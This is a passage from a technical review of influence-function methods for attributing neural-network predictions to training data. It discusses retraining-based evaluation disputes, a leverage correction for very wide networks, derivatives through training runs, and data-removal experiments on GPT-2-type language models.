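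The repetitions are an improvement, but the experiment was different because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for its parameters. As with the classifier of dogs and fish, this is essentially a convex problem, so depth can do little to make the estimates less accurate. They also describe the proposed cause inconsistently, writing in the text that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with network size but in a figure caption that there was no difference.

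Their larger experiments agreed with the earlier ones. Over ten repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network on MNIST showed a significant correlation between the estimates and the retraining results. So the dispute is mainly about why the two differ in larger networks.

One objection was to using rank correlation to judge the estimates. The correlation was about 0.85 in two examples, an Iris network and an MNIST network. In the Iris network the predicted changes followed the actual ones closely apart from their scale, but in the MNIST network many were far off. A high rank correlation can therefore make the estimates look more accurate than they are. The objection doesn't explain the low correlations, because estimates that are badly out of order can't accurately predict effects that differ clearly in size.

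The objection to retraining is stronger. Epifano and colleagues recorded the test loss throughout retraining. It settled smoothly in the Iris network but jumped sharply in the MNIST network, which they took as a sign that the parameters had left the original minimum. Basu and colleagues had defended the shortcut of retraining from the trained weights by showing that it gave parameters and correlations similar to those from retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues later found a large gap between the two methods for several networks, one of the five sources of disagreement they measured. The shortcut may therefore be adequate for some networks and misleading for others.

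Epifano and colleagues concluded that, because the retraining test is flawed, there is no evidence that influence-based explanations are inaccurate. That conclusion is too favorable to the method, because someone who relies on influence scores to explain a medical prediction needs evidence that they are accurate, and the flawed test can't provide that either.

### Very wide networks and leverage

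Greater width made the estimates worse on Iris, but extremely wide networks have so many parameters that each needs to change only slightly to fit the data. A linear approximation around the starting parameters can therefore stay accurate throughout training. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) used this to calculate leave-one-out effects without the Hessian.

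They studied networks with two layers, trained only the first, and penalized the squared distance from the starting parameters with strength λ. As the width grows, the predictions approach those of a kernel method with squared loss. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to the parameters. For this kernel method, removing a training point changes a test prediction by exactly

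−αr / (1 − h)

where α is the weight of the point's label in the test prediction, r is the point's residual and h is its leverage. This is the same correction for leverage as in least squares.

Zhang and Zhang compared the resulting changes in test loss with those from leave-one-out retraining, using 5,000 images from two classes and the 40 most influential training images.

| Width of the hidden layer | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, rank | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, rank |
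|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

The ordinary influence formula leaves out the divisor 1 − h, so its estimate of the change in the prediction is too small by the fraction h. Zhang and Zhang showed that this fraction is at least

λ_min / (λ_min + λ)

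where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for the training data. If λ equals λ_min, the estimate misses at least half of the change. If λ is a tenth of λ_min, it misses at least 91 per cent. With a weak penalty, the network fits every training label almost exactly, and the formula mistakes the tiny residual for a sign that the point hardly matters.

This partly explains why the estimates are less accurate without weight decay, and the explanation does not depend on multiple minima or negative curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaling would remove the error in this setting. The estimates were worst for training images in sparsely populated regions of the data, which is consistent with the role of leverage.

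It is uncertain how far this result applies to ordinary networks. The proof requires a width that grows with at least the eighth power of the number of training points, which for 5,000 images is a 30-digit number. So only the experiments support the result for networks of realistic size, and they used networks with one trained layer and a special penalty. A deep network of ordinary width can move far enough from its starting parameters for the linear approximation to fail.

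Zhang and Zhang also flipped 40 per cent of the labels and tracked influence during training. Early on, correctly labelled images were the most influential for most test images. Wrongly labelled images became the most influential as the model began to fit them, and their influence later declined. A formula that uses only the final parameters can't show these changes.

### Differentiating the training run

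Muñoz-González and colleagues used the derivative through the training steps for poisoning, but it can also measure the influence of a training example. Satoshi Hara and others calculated it in 2019 for models trained by stochastic gradient descent. Their recursion is the same, except that they differentiated with respect to the example's weight instead of its input.

The four-point line shows the difference this makes. Training starts at a slope of 0 with a step size of 0.01 and stops after 14 steps, when the slope is about 1. The table compares two predictions with the result of deleting each point and repeating the 14 steps from a slope of 0. The other points keep their weight of ¼.

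| Point deleted | Influence formula at the final slope | Derivative of the run | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.033 | −0.030 | −0.031 |
| (2, 1) | 0.066 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| (3, 3) | −0.001 | −0.072 | −0.088 |
| (4, 8) | −0.535 | −0.482 | −0.632 |

The influence formula again gives (3, 3) almost no effect. But this point pulled the slope upward during the whole run, and the derivative of the run includes that pull. The derivative is only a linear approximation, and for (4, 8) it misses about a quarter of the change. The influence formula happens to be closer for that point.

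Calculating the derivative separately for every training example would require a vector as long as the parameter vector for each one. Working backwards is more efficient. The calculation starts with the gradient of the test loss at the end of training and moves back through the training steps. It multiplies the gradient at each step by I − ηHₜ, where η is the step size and Hₜ is the Hessian at that step, and takes inner products with the training gradients along the way. One backward pass gives the effect of every training example on one test quantity, and takes roughly as much compute as a small number of training runs. It also needs the parameters from every step. For a model with a billion parameters, 1,000 sets take up 4 terabytes, but the program can instead save a few sets and recompute the rest from them.

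Later methods make different compromises. Chen and others (2021) used the training path to avoid the Hessian. SOURCE (Bae and others, 2024) divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates the derivative of one complete run exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues describe SOURCE and MAGIC as promising closer agreement with leave-one-out retraining, but left them out of their experiments because neither scales well to many test queries. MAGIC scales poorly because its exact calculation needs a new backward pass for each query.

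Even an exact derivative concerns only a run with the same starting parameters, data order and other random choices.

### Language models retrained without chosen data

Leave-one-out retraining does not work as a test for language model pretraining, because removing one sentence among hundreds of millions changes almost nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues (2026) instead trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with everything of one kind removed, such as all sentences containing a certain grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the construction, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences.

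The models learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). The researchers tested four grammatical constructions, including reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") and words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. Each model saw pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the construction was correct. Removing the relevant sentences from the larger corpora lowered accuracy to chance or below for three constructions. The exception was sentences like "There are few cars", possibly because the filter missed some examples.

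Facts were harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues took 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, occurred together in at least ten places in Wikipedia. The full model got 20.5 per cent of them right. A model trained without the sentences that mentioned both names, and without many that mentioned only one, still got 17.3 per cent right. The full model got only 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong.

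For the queries that met this condition, the researchers scored a sample of about 5 million sentences with three approximations to the influence formula. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly. TrackStar adjusts for how the gradients vary together, and K-FAC approximates the curvature layer by layer. All three used compressed gradients scaled to the same length. The researchers ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on a wrong one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed data. The table gives the best result of the three methods for the models trained on the most data.

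| What the model learned | Share of the top ten from the removed data |
|---|---|
| "There are few …" | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | at most 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | at most 26% |

For facts, even 26 per cent is far above chance, because only a tiny share of the 5 million sentences mention both names. So the scores contain information about where the model learned something, but it is less clear whether they contain more than a keyword search could find. BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, found reflexives perfectly and did about as well as the best influence method on word order in questions. It did worse in the other cases, but for facts it was at a disadvantage, because subtracting the score for the wrong answer reduced it to little more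 than a search for the name in the correct answer.

Selecting a sentence from outside the removed data is not necessarily a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Most of the grammatical misses had a connection of this kind. Of the top ten sentences that K-FAC selected for facts from Wikipedia, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two names and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attributed these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

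Unlike the earlier correlations, the study tests whether high scores go to data of a relevant kind. It doesn't test whether removing the ten highest-scoring sentences would change the model's answer, or by how much. Of the three methods, K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was generally the weakest. Some of these differences could be noise, because the study used only one random seed for each amount of data.

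Other recent comparisons are mixed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Quirke and others found in 2026 that K-FAC's estimates matched leave-one-out effects better than TrackStar's did in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. Jaburi and others found in 2025 that estimates that left out the Hessian were often as good as those from a refined version of K-FAC. Ruis and others reported in 2025 that, for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. They did not retrain those models without the documents, so in the remaining cases the scores may have been wrong or the models may have learned the fact from other text.
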